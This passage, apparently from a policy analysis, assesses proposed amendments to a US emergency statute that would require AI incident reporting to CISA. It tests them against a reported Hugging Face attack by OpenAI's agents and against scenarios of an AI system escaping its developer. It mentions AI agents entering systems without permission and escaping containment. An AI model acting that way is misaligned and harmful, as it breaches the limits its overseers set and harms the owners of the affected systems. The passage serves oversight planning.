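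Clause 3 is a small AI law inside a general statute, and it would attract the most opposition. It requires less than the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. That bill would make developers give the National Security Agency access to models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, extendable by another 30, and a company could generally release it only after acting on the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clause 3 would be easier to pass because it would not delay any release, but it would give the government no way to prevent a bad one.

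The threshold in clause 3 is based on a company's total spending instead of the cost of one model. When training gets cheaper, developers tend to spend the savings on more training, so this threshold should stay useful for longer. The clause would also have to override the Act's current limit on the Secretary's authority.

Clause 4 names one agency because the present Act spreads the work widely. The Secretary and the head of FEMA must consult senior representatives of 17 offices, according to PolicyRisk's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*, and none of them has to do anything in an emergency. The clause also sets specific tasks and deadlines because these are easier to enforce in court. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that judges can order a federal agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but cannot supervise how well it pursues a broad goal, so a duty to "respond appropriately"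 would be almost impossible to enforce. Even with deadlines, somebody would need standing to sue, and no court could act within the first two hours.

The Hugging Face attack gives a rough test. OpenAI would have had to give notice by 21 July, a day after it realised its agents were probably responsible and two weeks before any report due under California's law. Because clause 4 applies to information from any source, CISA's deadlines would have started running no later than 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Meeting these deadlines would not have stopped the attack, which ended on 13 July, but other companies could have started searching their records sooner.

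In case C, the amendment would close the reporting gap at hour 0 and put one agency in charge by hour 2 or 3. At hour 6, that agency would still need an existing emergency power to deal with an unwilling cloud company, unless Congress also passed something like the Kill Switch Act with a better definition. In case B, CISA would get an earlier warning if the attackers' AI system had escaped from its developer, but not if they were using a public model with permission. The amendment would barely affect the early stage of case A, because a group that asks a chatbot about viruses does not enter anyone's computers. Requiring developers to report suspicious users would help at that stage, but it would considerably reduce privacy.

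Too many notices could also be a problem. It may become common for AI agents to stray into systems without permission, and an agency that receives a hundred notices a day will start treating the two-hour rule as a formality. The Secretary would need authority to exempt trivial cases, but a careless exemption could also cover a serious one.

Congress would have to fund the work separately. In November, Senate appropriators recommended about $2.68 billion for CISA, and an AI duty officer would compete for funding with the agency's work for water systems, hospitals and local governments. The amendment also sets no standard for containing an AI system, so the likelihood of an escape would still depend on state law and developers' own policies. It should therefore state that it does not displace stricter state laws. Otherwise, companies could argue that a federal duty to report an escape had replaced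 a state duty to guard against one.
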